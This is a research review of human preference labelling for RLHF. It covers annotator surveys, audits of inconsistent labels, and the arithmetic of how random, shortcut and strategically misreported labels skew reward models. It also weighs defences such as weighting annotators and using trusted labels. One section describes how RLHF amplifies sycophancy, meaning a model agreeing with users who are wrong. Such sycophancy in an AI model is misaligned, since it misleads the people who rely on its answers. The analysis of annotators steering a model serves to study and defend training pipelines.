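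Platforms publish figures for how many annotators fail checks when they know they are training a model, but nobody has measured how many of the same people would fail while doing the same work for a human reader. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the failure rate comes from knowing that a machine will use the work. Suppose 20 per cent of a vendor's annotators fail. That knowledge accounts for 2 percentage points if 18 per cent would also fail when working for a human reader, but 15 points if only 5 per cent would.

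## What interviews and data audits show about preference labelling

Unlike attention checks, which only measure how many annotators fail, interviews and surveys can show whether the people who label data think about the machine that will learn from it, and whether they mind teaching it. Audits of finished datasets can show how reliable the labels are. Researchers have mostly done interviews and surveys separately from audits, so very little evidence connects how annotators feel with how well they label.

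### What annotators know about their audience

Searches up to December 2026 found no figures on how often vendors tell annotators who the client is or what the labels are for, or on how many annotators believe that a person reads their work. The available evidence comes mostly from workers' own accounts.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers at 28 vendors in the United States and interviews with 15 of them, all between April and July 2025. Some rated search results or chatbot answers, while others moderated content or wrote examples. Technology companies buy this work through long chains of suppliers, but some workers knew whose product they were improving. Kirn Gill II, who worked for the vendor Telus, described comparing results from two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side.

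Gill also said that the people behind AI systems are treated as "little more than employee ID numbers". Another worker, who evaluated AI writing for the vendor GlobalLogic, said, "I am treated like a robot." Both were complaining about employers, not about the models. People who feel that nobody notices their work may lose interest in it, as the MIT students did when the experimenter ignored their sheets, but that could happen whether a person or a model uses the labels.

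The workers described other obstacles to careful work. More than half of those with a time allowance for each task thought it was often too short for accurate work, and 87 per cent of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they had too little training. Their median pay was $15 an hour. An annotator who runs out of time or doesn't understand the task will make the same mistakes whether a person or a machine uses the work.

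These percentages may not hold for American annotators in general. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks, where people with complaints were probably more likely to answer.

### Pride in teaching a machine

Some annotators like the idea that a machine is learning from them. *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports on 75 people in South Korea who spent three months in 2020 drawing boxes around objects in video clips and naming what was in them. The project began by teaching them all how algorithms learn from labels. Afterwards, 32 of the labellers volunteered for a short test and an interview.

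Seven of the 32 said they were proud to help improve AI, and 13 said they took the job because they were interested in AI. One 61-year-old man was proud to have contributed to deep learning by doing simple, boring work that young people avoid. A 53-year-old woman worried that her "AI kid" would learn too well and take people's jobs.

Each clip needed at least six labels, and the same woman said she saved time by looking for objects that could take several, such as a person, whose sex, age and clothing she could label separately. Each label might be correct, but if many annotators do this, the dataset will consist mostly of labels for people. Her affection for the machine evidently did not stop her from taking the easy route, although one person's remarks are weak evidence about annotators in general.

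Some labellers also noticed the labelling tool improving and thought their own work was the cause. They were mistaken, but the belief seems to have kept them interested. Annotators who compare answers for a model that comes out months later don't see this kind of progress while they work.

The study by You and colleagues had no comparison group that went without the lesson, so it could not show whether the lesson made anyone more careful. The researchers recruited interviewees through the leaders of the organisations that had hired them, which may have favoured contented workers. The labellers' leaders and trainers also checked all their output and sent comments almost every day. People may find it easier to take pride in teaching a machine when somebody they know looks at the result.

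### Training one's own replacement

The Korean labeller's worry about jobs is common among the American data workers. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52 per cent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent believed the same of their own. Vendors now recruit professionals to teach AI their occupations. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), one vendor, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of at least $133 each.

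*Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Peter Landry of when such a person would have a reason to hold back. In the model, an employee must help to train an AI system and loses the job once the training succeeds. The employee can cooperate, put in less effort, or obstruct the training while still doing the rest of the job. Someone whose job is worth $1,000 a month more to them than their next best option gains $1,000 from every month of delay. A threat to fire them is weak because the employer would lose the help it needs. An employer that relies on wages alone may have to accept slower training. A credible completion bonus removes the slowdown if it is as large as the advantage the worker would have got from the job without AI.

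This reasoning fits an expert whom the employer cannot easily replace much better than one of Mercor's 30,000 contractors. A single contractor who labels badly will hardly delay development, and the company can find someone else. Annotators with rare skills are in between. If a developer has only five specialists in a branch of tax law, each of them has some power to slow the project. But the theoretical model describes incentives and contains no data on how often people act on them.

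*Labor as Capital* comes closer to showing what people do when they learn that AI may be trained on their work. In its experiment, 1,039 employed Americans on Prolific watched one of two short videos. Both showed AI performing office tasks, but only one explained that companies can train such systems on data from monitoring their employees. People who saw that explanation said they would be more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to leave their work undocumented. Among participants with useful knowledge stored in places such as private messages or their AI chat history, those who had seen the explanation were about 6 per cent less willing to share it with their employer.

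The experiment also covered work that participants were actually doing. Many earned extra money by answering surveys, and those who had seen the explanation were less willing to let their answers train an AI that would answer surveys in their place. According to a Harvard summary, apparently of a later version of the study, 41 per cent of those who had seen the explanation refused to hand over past survey data for a $10 bonus, compared with 25 per cent of those who had watched the other video.

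That large difference is in whether people supply data, not in how good the data are. When someone openly refuses, the developer loses a contributor but gets no bad labels from them. The explanation also mentioned surveillance, which many people dislike in itself, so the refusals may not have been a reaction to the AI alone.

Commercial annotators have already agreed to supply data for AI, so the people who object most strongly are probably missing from the workforce. Others may object but need the money. In the union survey, 86 per cent of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. A reluctant annotator who can't afford to refuse may be more likely than a willing one to do the minimum. To test this, researchers would need to ask annotators how they feel about the model and then measure their accuracy on the same job. *Bias in the Loop*, described earlier, has the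 closest result: people with more negative views of AI were better at catching errors they attributed to it.

### Reports of misconduct

Searches up to December 2026 found no documented case of a paid annotator deliberately sabotaging preference data. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because a malicious click looks the same as an honest one. A vendor would notice a saboteur only if the saboteur disagreed with other annotators often enough to fail its checks, and even then it would probably blame carelessness. Vendors also have little reason to publicise such a case, and many annotators have signed agreements not to discuss their work.

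Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of OpenAI's many thousands of contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. A contractor who does this may resent the machine, but may equally be tired or in a hurry. The firings show that a client sometimes notices and objects, but not that contractors would have been more honest if they had expected a person to read their work.

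### What agreement rates measure

Developers usually judge preference data by how often two people choose the same answer. Lodoen and Orchard report 76 per cent agreement among annotators whom OpenAI had screened for agreeing with one another, and 63 per cent among those whom Anthropic had selected for writing well. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reports about 73 per cent agreement among the people who labelled its training data. Two people who click at random agree half the time, so these rates are 13 to 26 points above chance.

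The figures measure different things. OpenAI's 73 per cent is how often labellers agreed with one another. Anthropic's 63 per cent, according to its original paper, is how often crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers, who may have had different standards. Selecting people who agree also raises the rate automatically, since it removes thoughtful dissenters along with careless workers. The figures therefore do not show that Anthropic's annotators were less careful than OpenAI's. Both figures date from the early 2020s, and searches found no comparable rate for a recent commercial model.

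Even an agreement rate that compares like with like cannot show why people disagree. Suppose that 100 annotators compare two answers, and 80 choose A and 20 choose B. Two annotators picked at random will agree about 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). At least three situations would produce this result.

| Reason for disagreement | Why 20 people chose B | If they saw the pair again | If the instructions were clearer |
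|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | All 100 would prefer A, but 40 click at random and half of those land on B | About 80 would repeat their choice | Little change |
| Different tastes | 20 people like B better | Nearly all would repeat it | Little change |
| Unclear instructions | 20 people think "helpful" means kind, and B is the kinder answer | Nearly all would repeat it | Most of the 20 would switch to A, if "helpful" meant informative |

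If knowing that a machine will learn from their labels made people less careful, agreement would fall. It would also fall if a developer hired a more varied group of people or if someone rewrote the guidelines badly. A developer who saw agreement drop from 73 to 68 per cent could not tell which of these had happened, and in practice all three usually contribute. The next section gives the arithmetic linking agreement to the share of careless annotators.

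Instructions can be unclear about the annotator's job as well as the meaning of a word. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three possible jobs. The first is to apply the developer's preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge. The second is to provide evidence about some fact, such as what users find funny. The third is to help decide how an AI should behave, as a representative of the public. Projects often mix these jobs without saying so.

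Suppose an annotator must choose between a funny joke with a swear word in it and a duller, clean one. An annotator applying the developer's preferences would choose the clean joke if the developer dislikes swearing. An annotator giving evidence about what amuses people would choose the rude one, and an annotator speaking for the public would choose whichever joke they think an AI *ought* to tell. Three honest, attentive annotators could therefore disagree because each has a different idea of the job. Knowing that a model will learn from the labels could change which job annotators think they are doing, as it perhaps did for the people who taught an AI to be fair.

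### Asking the same person twice

Repeated items, described earlier, can help to separate carelessness from taste. In a 2026 audit, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for repeated items and for items that were merely similar. They argue that before combining people's preferences, developers should check that the labels express preferences at all. They borrow the idea of a "non-attitude" from political science, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

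Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about what people value, to genuine preferences, which stay stable. Constructed preferences fall in between. People form these on the spot from whatever catches their attention, so a change of wording can change the answer. A separate category, measurement artifacts, covers responses that go wrong because of the task, for example when someone misunderstands it.

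They propose four tests of where a response belongs:

- Does the annotator give the same answer to the same item on another occasion?
- Does the answer survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Does it survive a change in the order of the options?
- Does it fit with the annotator's answers to related items?

None of these tests can detect people who consistently misread the instructions. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean kind will pass all four.

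Few preference datasets contain the data these tests need. Ghafouri and colleagues chose two that allow some of the tests, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores out of 100. Some people in PRISM scored the same item more than once, while those in PluriHarms scored similar requests but never identical ones. The researchers paired similar items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent. The median annotator's share was 56 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure unless a few people with many repeated items were far more consistent than everyone else.

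In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had scored an identical reply from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers read each case and classified the response.

| Type of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
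| Measurement artifact | 4 | A chatbot that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot's agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good scored 63 and 85 |

The table covers only inconsistent cases, so 25 out of 44 is not the rate of non-attitudes among all labels. The categories also depend heavily on judgment. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not imagine anyone having a real preference about them. But someone who scores "Hi there!" at 10 and later at 100 may have stopped paying attention, which is the possibility that matters most here.

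Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that it varies with the wording and the kind of content. This is a reasonable argument against blaming a few people who never read anything, but it is less convincing against occasional lapses. People can pass an attention check and still skim the next item. They are probably more likely to skim a greeting than a question about politics, so carelessness would vary with the content too.

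PluriHarms offers a better test of wording. Its 100 annotators scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, and three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. Each annotator's two scores for a pair were compared, and they differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language. The second request may have sounded like ordinary engineering, or the annotator may not have understood it. With only three pairs, the result could depend heavily on the particular sentences.

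Both datasets record scores, whereas most preference data record a choice between two answers. Scores are easier to shift, because a generous mood or politeness can raise both answers' scores without changing which one a person prefers. Inconsistency rates in these audits are therefore probably higher than they would be for comparisons of the same material, at least where one answer is clearly better.

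### How leaving people out reversed the verdict

Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts, because the consistent and inconsistent annotators had different standards. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the rest.

Removing inconsistent people from a panel can change its verdict. Suppose ten people judge a request and four call it harmful, so the majority lets it pass. Five of the ten are inconsistent, and only one of those five called it harmful. Without them, three of the remaining five call it harmful, so the majority now rejects it. A model trained on all ten people's labels would learn to be more permissive than one trained only on the consistent people's labels.

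Some of the reversals in the 18.6 per cent are due to having fewer people, since leaving out half of a panel at random would also change a few close results. The link between consistency and severity may also be partly automatic, because someone who scores nearly every request between 90 and 100 can't produce a gap of 15 points and will look both severe and consistent. An annotator who drags the slider to the top every time without reading would get a perfect score for consistency.

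Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as an open question whether leaving out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. They also found that annotators' demographics, politics, psychology and behaviour barely predicted who would be inconsistent. A vendor would therefore have to identify these annotators by repeating some items and seeing whose answers change, since it couldn't screen them out by such traits when hiring.

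### When an annotator's state changes

An annotator may also judge differently at the end of a distressing week than at the beginning. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people working under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional approval, and that a model trained on their choices would learn to give such answers. The paper sets out a method for testing this hypothesis, including predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but reports no results.

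Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material. There is little evidence about people who compare answers. They might be under similar strain if vendors move workers between the two kinds of task, or if the prompts concern abuse or suicide, but public sources rarely show how often either happens.

Their argument about averaging applies to audiences too. Suppose that a share f of the labels comes from people in an altered state, which raises their chance of choosing a sympathetic answer by δ. The share of all labels that favour the sympathetic answer then rises by

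f × δ.

If a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators and the strain adds 15 percentage points, the total rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels doesn't average out this bias.

Shared conditions also make such a shift harder to detect. If people in the same office tend to err together, each extra person adds less information. For clusters of n people whose judgments have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent opinions in a workforce of N is roughly

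N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 48. The margin of error for a percentage near 50 is then about 14 points instead of 3, so a 3-point shift could not be distinguished from sampling error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the correlation for illustration, and nobody has measured it among preference annotators.

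Nearly every paid annotator knows that a machine will learn from their labels, so this is an extreme case, with f close to 1. Strain comes and goes, so an auditor with access to a vendor's records could look for its effects in labels that drift during a shift or after a run of disturbing prompts. The same audit would not reveal the effect of knowing that the labels train a model, because that knowledge stays constant from day to day.

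The planned pilot would test models rather than annotators. It would give 200 prompts, on subjects such as grief, loneliness and plain facts, to three versions of one open model saved at successive stages of its training. Software would then measure how quickly and how strongly each version offers sympathy. A difference between the versions could show that the measurements work, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that it could not show that anyone's state of mind caused the difference, because the versions also learned from different data by different methods.

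### One audience for the whole dataset

Neither audit can isolate the effect of the audience, because neither varies it. Repeating an item can show that an annotator is inconsistent, but not whether the same annotator would have been more consistent for a human reader. And if an annotator always chose the more polite answer because a model would learn from it, that would count as a genuine preference under the four tests.

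Vendors could look for this effect in their own records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes in labels around events such as new guidelines or a new vendor policy. If a vendor started telling annotators on a particular date that their labels would train a model, it could compare labels from the weeks before and after. The comparison would be useful only if the pay, prompts and models stayed the same, and if annotators hadn't already guessed how their labels would be used.

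Outsiders would have more trouble, because they would need to know what each project told its annotators, and researchers often leave out much more basic facts. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier review of papers that trained classifiers on Twitter posts. Among the papers that created new human labels, about 75 per cent gave some information about who the labellers were and 55 per cent gave the number of labellers. None reported how much crowdworkers were paid.

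## Calculations of what careless and strategic labels do to a reward model

Nobody knows how many more careless preference labels annotators give because they expect a machine to use them, but we can calculate what a given number of bad labels would do to a reward model. The developer has to buy more labels if a fifth of annotators click at random, but if that fifth all take the same shortcut, the reward model can end up scoring the worse answer higher.

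### When careless annotators flip coins

Suppose that a share p of attentive annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and that a share ε of all annotators flip coins. Half the coin-flippers land on A, so the share of labels favouring A is

(1 − ε)p + ε/2.

With p at 0.8 and ε at 0.2, the share of labels favoring A is 0.64 + 0.10, or 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that reproduces a share q is ln(q / (1 − q)), so A still scores higher than B, but the gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05.

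Random labels shrink the reward gap between two answers most when attentive annotators nearly all agree. If 99 per cent of attentive annotators reject a dangerous answer, the gap should be 4.6, but if a fifth of all annotators choose at random, it falls to 2.1. A reward model trained on these labels would still rank the dangerous answer lower, but would penalise it too lightly.

Coin-flipping also makes each label less informative. For pairs that divide people almost evenly, a developer needs about 1/(1 − ε)² times as many labels to identify the better answer as reliably as before, which is 1.56 times as many for ε = 0.2. For the 80–20 pair, the figure is about 1.9 times, because the resulting 74–26 split also varies more from sample to sample than the original.

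Agreement between annotators falls too. Two attentive people agree on the 80–20 pair 68 per cent of the time. With a fifth of annotators flipping coins, two people picked at random agree about 62 per cent of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). In general,

agreement = 1/2 + (1 − ε)² × (attentive agreement − 1/2).

A developer can also use this formula to estimate the change in the share of attentive annotators from a change in agreement. If agreement drops from 73 to 68 per cent, its excess over chance has fallen from 23 points to 18. The square root of 18/23 is 0.88, so the share of attentive annotators must have fallen by about 12 per cent. This works only if nothing else changed and the careless annotators click at random.

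### How much random error a model can tolerate

Experiments broadly confirm that reward models can learn despite a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment with HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people graded how strongly they preferred one answer over another. The experimenters replaced a share of the grades with random ones, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result, and used two public benchmarks to test how well it picked the better answer.

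| Labels replaced at random | Correct on RewardBench | Correct on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| All | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the score on one benchmark by 4 points and did not lower the other. Limited data may explain the loss. With unlimited data, the model would still learn the correct ranking, but when half of the 8,700 labels are random, the dataset carries only about as much information as 2,200 of the original labels. The experimenters trained with a single random seed, so small differences are unreliable. The reasoning score, for example, was higher with 75 per cent of labels replaced than with 50 per cent.

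*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), an older study, reversed labels instead of randomising them. A coin-flip is right half the time, so 20 per cent of annotators flipping coins do as much harm as reversing 10 per cent of labels. When fewer than 30 per cent of labels were wrong, each additional 10 points of error lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, each additional 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45 per cent of labels wrong, the equivalent of nine in ten annotators flipping coins.

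*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, at 39 per cent. For carelessness alone to produce that much noise, 78 per cent of the annotators would have to be choosing at random, since random choices are wrong half the time. Much of the noise probably comes from difficult comparisons and differences in taste instead, since people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

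### When careless annotators pick the longer answer

An annotator in a hurry may choose whichever answer looks more thorough. If a share ε of annotators always pick the longer answer, and the better one is shorter, the better answer gets only

(1 − ε)p

of the labels. With p at 0.6 and ε at 0.2, that is 0.48, so the worse answer wins. More labels make this worse: a majority vote picks the better answer 47 per cent of the time with three labels, and about 10 per cent of the time with 1,001.

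Close comparisons are the easiest to reverse. If 80 per cent of attentive annotators prefer the shorter answer, more than 37 per cent of all annotators must take the shortcut of always choosing the longer one before the ranking changes. If 55 per cent prefer the shorter answer, just over 9 per cent is enough.

When the longer answer is the better one, the same shortcut overstates its quality by raising its share from 60 to 68 per cent. Suppose that length and quality are unrelated across the dataset, and that attentive annotators prefer the better answer 60–40 in every pair. The shortcut then leads a reward model that fits all the labels to give an answer more for being longer (0.42 points) than for being better (0.34 points), even though four in five annotators read everything carefully.

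On these pairs, the shortcut would even make agreement *rise* slightly, from 52 to about 53 per cent.

Training the language model can then turn a small error in the scores into a large change in behaviour. In theory, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/λ), where gap is the difference between their scores and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table uses a 60–40 pair in which the better answer is shorter. It assumes the starting model gives each answer half the time and sets λ at 0.1 for illustration.

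| | All attentive | A fifth flip coins | A fifth pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring the better answer | 60% | 58% | 48% |
| Its lead in the reward scores | 0.41 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| How often the trained model gives it | 98% | 96% | 31% |

Even a bias too small to reverse any clear preference can change how often the trained model gives an answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that shifting the labels on a pair of answers from 50–50 to 53–47 adds 0.12 to the score gap. With the same penalty, the trained model would then give the favoured answer 77 per cent of the time.

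*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. The paper studies sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, but its theorem covers any behaviour. Training makes a behaviour more common if answers that show it are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly. The increase also depends on how often the starting model behaves that way. The 0.12-point advantage that raises an answer from 50 to 77 per cent would raise one from 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent. In the paper's computational experiments, reward gaps were common and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration tested.

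Length is a realistic example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer answer, and others in which trained models wrote longer answers than those in their training data. But people often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer, and the tendency has limits. According to *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, annotators favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large, though neither tendency was very strong.

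The noise experiments described above do not test what happens when annotators all err in the same direction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* includes a condition called "systematic shift", which barely affected the reward model. But the experimenters moved grades one step up or down the scale with equal probability, so the errors had no overall direction.

### When annotators try to steer the model

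Annotators can also read both answers carefully but misreport which one they prefer in order to influence the model. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse when misreporting would benefit an annotator. They assume that each annotator values certain qualities in an answer and that the developer trains the AI to maximise the annotators' average satisfaction.

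One of their examples has two annotators and two possible styles of answer. To make it concrete, suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. A balanced style scores ½ for each quality, while a terse style scores ¾ for brevity and 0 for warmth.

| | Ana's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced style | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Terse style | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

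If Ana and Ben are both honest, the developer chooses the balanced style. But Ana, who doesn't mind warmth either way, can pretend to dislike it as much as she likes brevity. The balanced style then seems to give her ½ − ½ = 0, so its total falls to 0.50 and the terse style wins with 0.75. Ana's real satisfaction rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while Ben's falls to zero. On a labelling page, she would do this by choosing the colder answer whenever two answers differed only in warmth.

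Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator can make the trained model almost worthless to everyone else. The annotator does this by claiming a strong preference for a quality that nobody cares about but that accompanies the answers the annotator wants.

They also prove that preventing such manipulation can greatly reduce how well the model satisfies annotators. A training method is "strategyproof" if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or 1 per cent with 100 annotators. The proof uses a theorem about voting from the 1970s. Roughly, if nobody can gain by voting dishonestly, the rule must either always pick one fixed voter's choice or always choose between the same two options. If training follows only one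 annotator's preferences, the resulting model may suit none of the other 99.

The proposed remedy estimates each annotator's preferences separately and uses the median weight for each quality. Suppose five annotators give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last one instead claims a weight of 5, the average rises from 0.4 to 1.28, but the median stays at 0.4. The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by training for the worst plausible case. It is only approximately strategyproof because estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but that room shrinks as each annotator provides more labels.

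The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If two annotators in five have nut allergies and badly want recipes to mention nuts, while the other three don't care, the median weight is zero. The method also needs a lot of data, because one part of its guaranteed limit on the loss grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of labels from each. To double the number of annotators without increasing that part, the developer would need four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total. The guarantee assumes that a model can adjust each quality independently, but it can hardly make an answer both shorter and more detailed.

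These results describe worst cases, and commercial annotators have much less power than Ana. Each supplies a tiny share of the labels, and a choice between A and B doesn't record how strongly they prefer one. They can exaggerate only by choosing one kind of answer more consistently. If annotators would all choose the warmer answer 60 per cent of the time, but a tenth of them choose it every time instead, its overall share rises from 60 to 64 per cent. The effects of groups that exaggerate in opposite directions can also cancel out.

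The model also assumes that annotators work out which misreport would serve them best. The people who rejected unfair offers in order to teach an AI fairness did not seem to do this, but they mostly changed their behavior in the same direction. If annotators do the same, their labels affect a reward model much as a shared shortcut would, even if no individual has a clever strategy.

### Which defences work in which case

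Buying several labels for each pair and taking the majority works well when some annotators flip coins. On the 80–20 pair, the majority of three attentive annotators picks A 90 per cent of the time. If a fifth of annotators flip coins, the majority of five picks A 89 per cent of the time. Extra labels either don't help or make the result worse when annotators share a shortcut.

Weighting annotators by their reliability is cheaper if the developer can tell who is careless. Removing all the coin-flippers would leave a developer needing 1.25 times as many labels instead of 1.56. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate reliability without an answer key by adding a number β for each worker to the Bradley–Terry formula:

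P(worker prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r_A − r_B)).

An ideal annotator has a β of 1, someone who answers at random has a β of 0, and someone who reverses every answer has a β of −1. The method alternates between estimating the scores and estimating each annotator's β until the two are consistent with each other.

Shejole and colleagues tested the weighted formula on about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older. On the original data, it ordered 79.2 per cent of pairs correctly, against 79.0 per cent for the plain formula. The gain was probably small because the dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed gold questions. The researchers then added simulated workers who clicked at random, always chose the same side of the screen or deliberately gave wrong answers. When these made up as much as 44 per cent of the workforce, the plain formula's performance dropped substantially,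 while the weighted formula's did not.

Weighting people's labels by reliability requires many labels from each person. In simulations without malicious workers, it did worse than the plain formula when labels were scarce, because there was too little information to judge each person's reliability.

In tests on real preference data, the gains are modest. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They estimated each annotator's reliability and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. A Llama model trained this way beat an older GPT-4 model on 46.6 per cent of difficult prompts, compared with 43.7 per cent after training on an unweighted vote. A Qwen model's figure fell slightly, from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent. Dropping the pairs that annotators felt least sure about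 raised the Llama model's figure to 45.2 per cent, about half the gain from weighting.

Weighting can backfire when careless annotators share a shortcut. If length is unrelated to quality in the 60–40 pairs and a fifth of annotators always pick the longer answer, a shortcut-taker agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 60 per cent of the time, and a careful annotator only about 52 per cent. A method that infers reliability from agreement would therefore give the shortcut-takers more weight. The simulated workers who always chose one side of the screen do not test this problem, because an answer's position is unrelated to its content. On clearer, 80–20 pairs, careful annotators agree with a random colleague 64 per cent of the time, more often than shortcut-takers do, so weighting helps again.

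Noise-robust training builds the expected error into the formula. If the developer knows that a fifth of annotators flip coins, it can subtract their 0.10 from the observed 0.74 and divide by 0.8 to recover the true 0.80. The same correction changes the 0.48 that a shortcut produces to 0.475, which is slightly further from the truth.

More elaborate methods can fail for a similar reason. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates how reliable each comparison is and gives less weight to those that don't fit the rest, which works only if most comparisons are reliable. If most labels on close pairs come from the shortcut, the method will give less weight to the careful ones. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data, in which a language model, a reward model or a simple rule identifies suspect labels for the developer to delete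 or reverse. A language model may share the annotators' bias. In the *Cheems* data, GPT annotators also favoured the longer answer when the difference was moderate.

A developer can't correct a shared bias without information from outside the biased labels. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a small set of trusted labels to correct errors whose frequency varies from pair to pair. This could help correct length bias if experts label the trusted set carefully. It would work less well against a bias that comes from knowing a model will learn from the labels, because the experts usually know that too.

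A developer who already suspects a particular bias can also limit what the reward model learns. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that score answers only on a written list of qualities, which makes them less likely to learn a bias that isn't on the list. The developer can also add an unwanted quality to the list and prevent the model from rewarding it. In one test of this kind, penalising sycophancy made the reward model less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

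Such corrections can go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports that existing length corrections often overcorrect. It recommends the narrower aim of making length irrelevant when answers are equally correct.

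| Defence | Coin-flipping | Shared shortcut | Strategic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labels per pair | Works, at a price | Can make the wrong result more certain | Fails if annotators push the same way |
| Weighting annotators | Works with enough labels from each | Can favour the shortcut on close pairs | Catches people who reverse most answers, but not selective exaggeration |
| Noise-robust training | Works if the assumed error rate is about right | Fails if it assumes random errors | Fails for the same reason |
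| Trusted labels or a limited list of qualities | Helps, but usually costs more than extra labels | Works if the developer suspects the bias and the trusted labels lack it | Works on the same conditions |
| Median of separate estimates | Needs many labels from each annotator | Limits the harm if only a minority take it | Limits the influence of a minority |

### Which audience effect would do the most damage

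A loss of effort would be the easiest audience effect to repair, provided it produced random errors. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points among the cell-markers who knew their labels would be discarded. If a machine audience lowered accuracy on preference labels by the same amount, from 75 to 67.8 per cent, it would be as if 29 per cent of annotators were flipping coins. The developer would need about twice as many labels, which would be expensive, but the reward model would still learn the right rankings.

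An increase in copying from chatbots would do more harm. Suppose the share of preference labels copied from a chatbot rose from 10 to 20 per cent, as the share of pasted captions did when ChatGPT was the judge. If 60 per cent of attentive annotators preferred the answer the chatbot rejected, that answer's share of the labels would fall from 54 to 48 per cent, enough to reverse the ranking. Copying does no damage where the chatbot agrees with people, but developers pay for human labels mainly because the two sometimes disagree. This is the most damaging of the effects at the sizes measured, although a few people who habitually paste could explain the increase in pasted captions.

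There is firmer evidence that people present themselves as more analytical to an AI, which Goergen and colleagues found across twelve studies. If this tendency leads annotators to favour answers that seem analytical, it might shift each person's choices only slightly, but it would affect nearly everyone. A shift of 3 points would have the 50-to-77 per cent effect calculated above. Collecting more labels or weighting annotators by reliability would not correct it, because few annotators would be unaffected and available for comparison.
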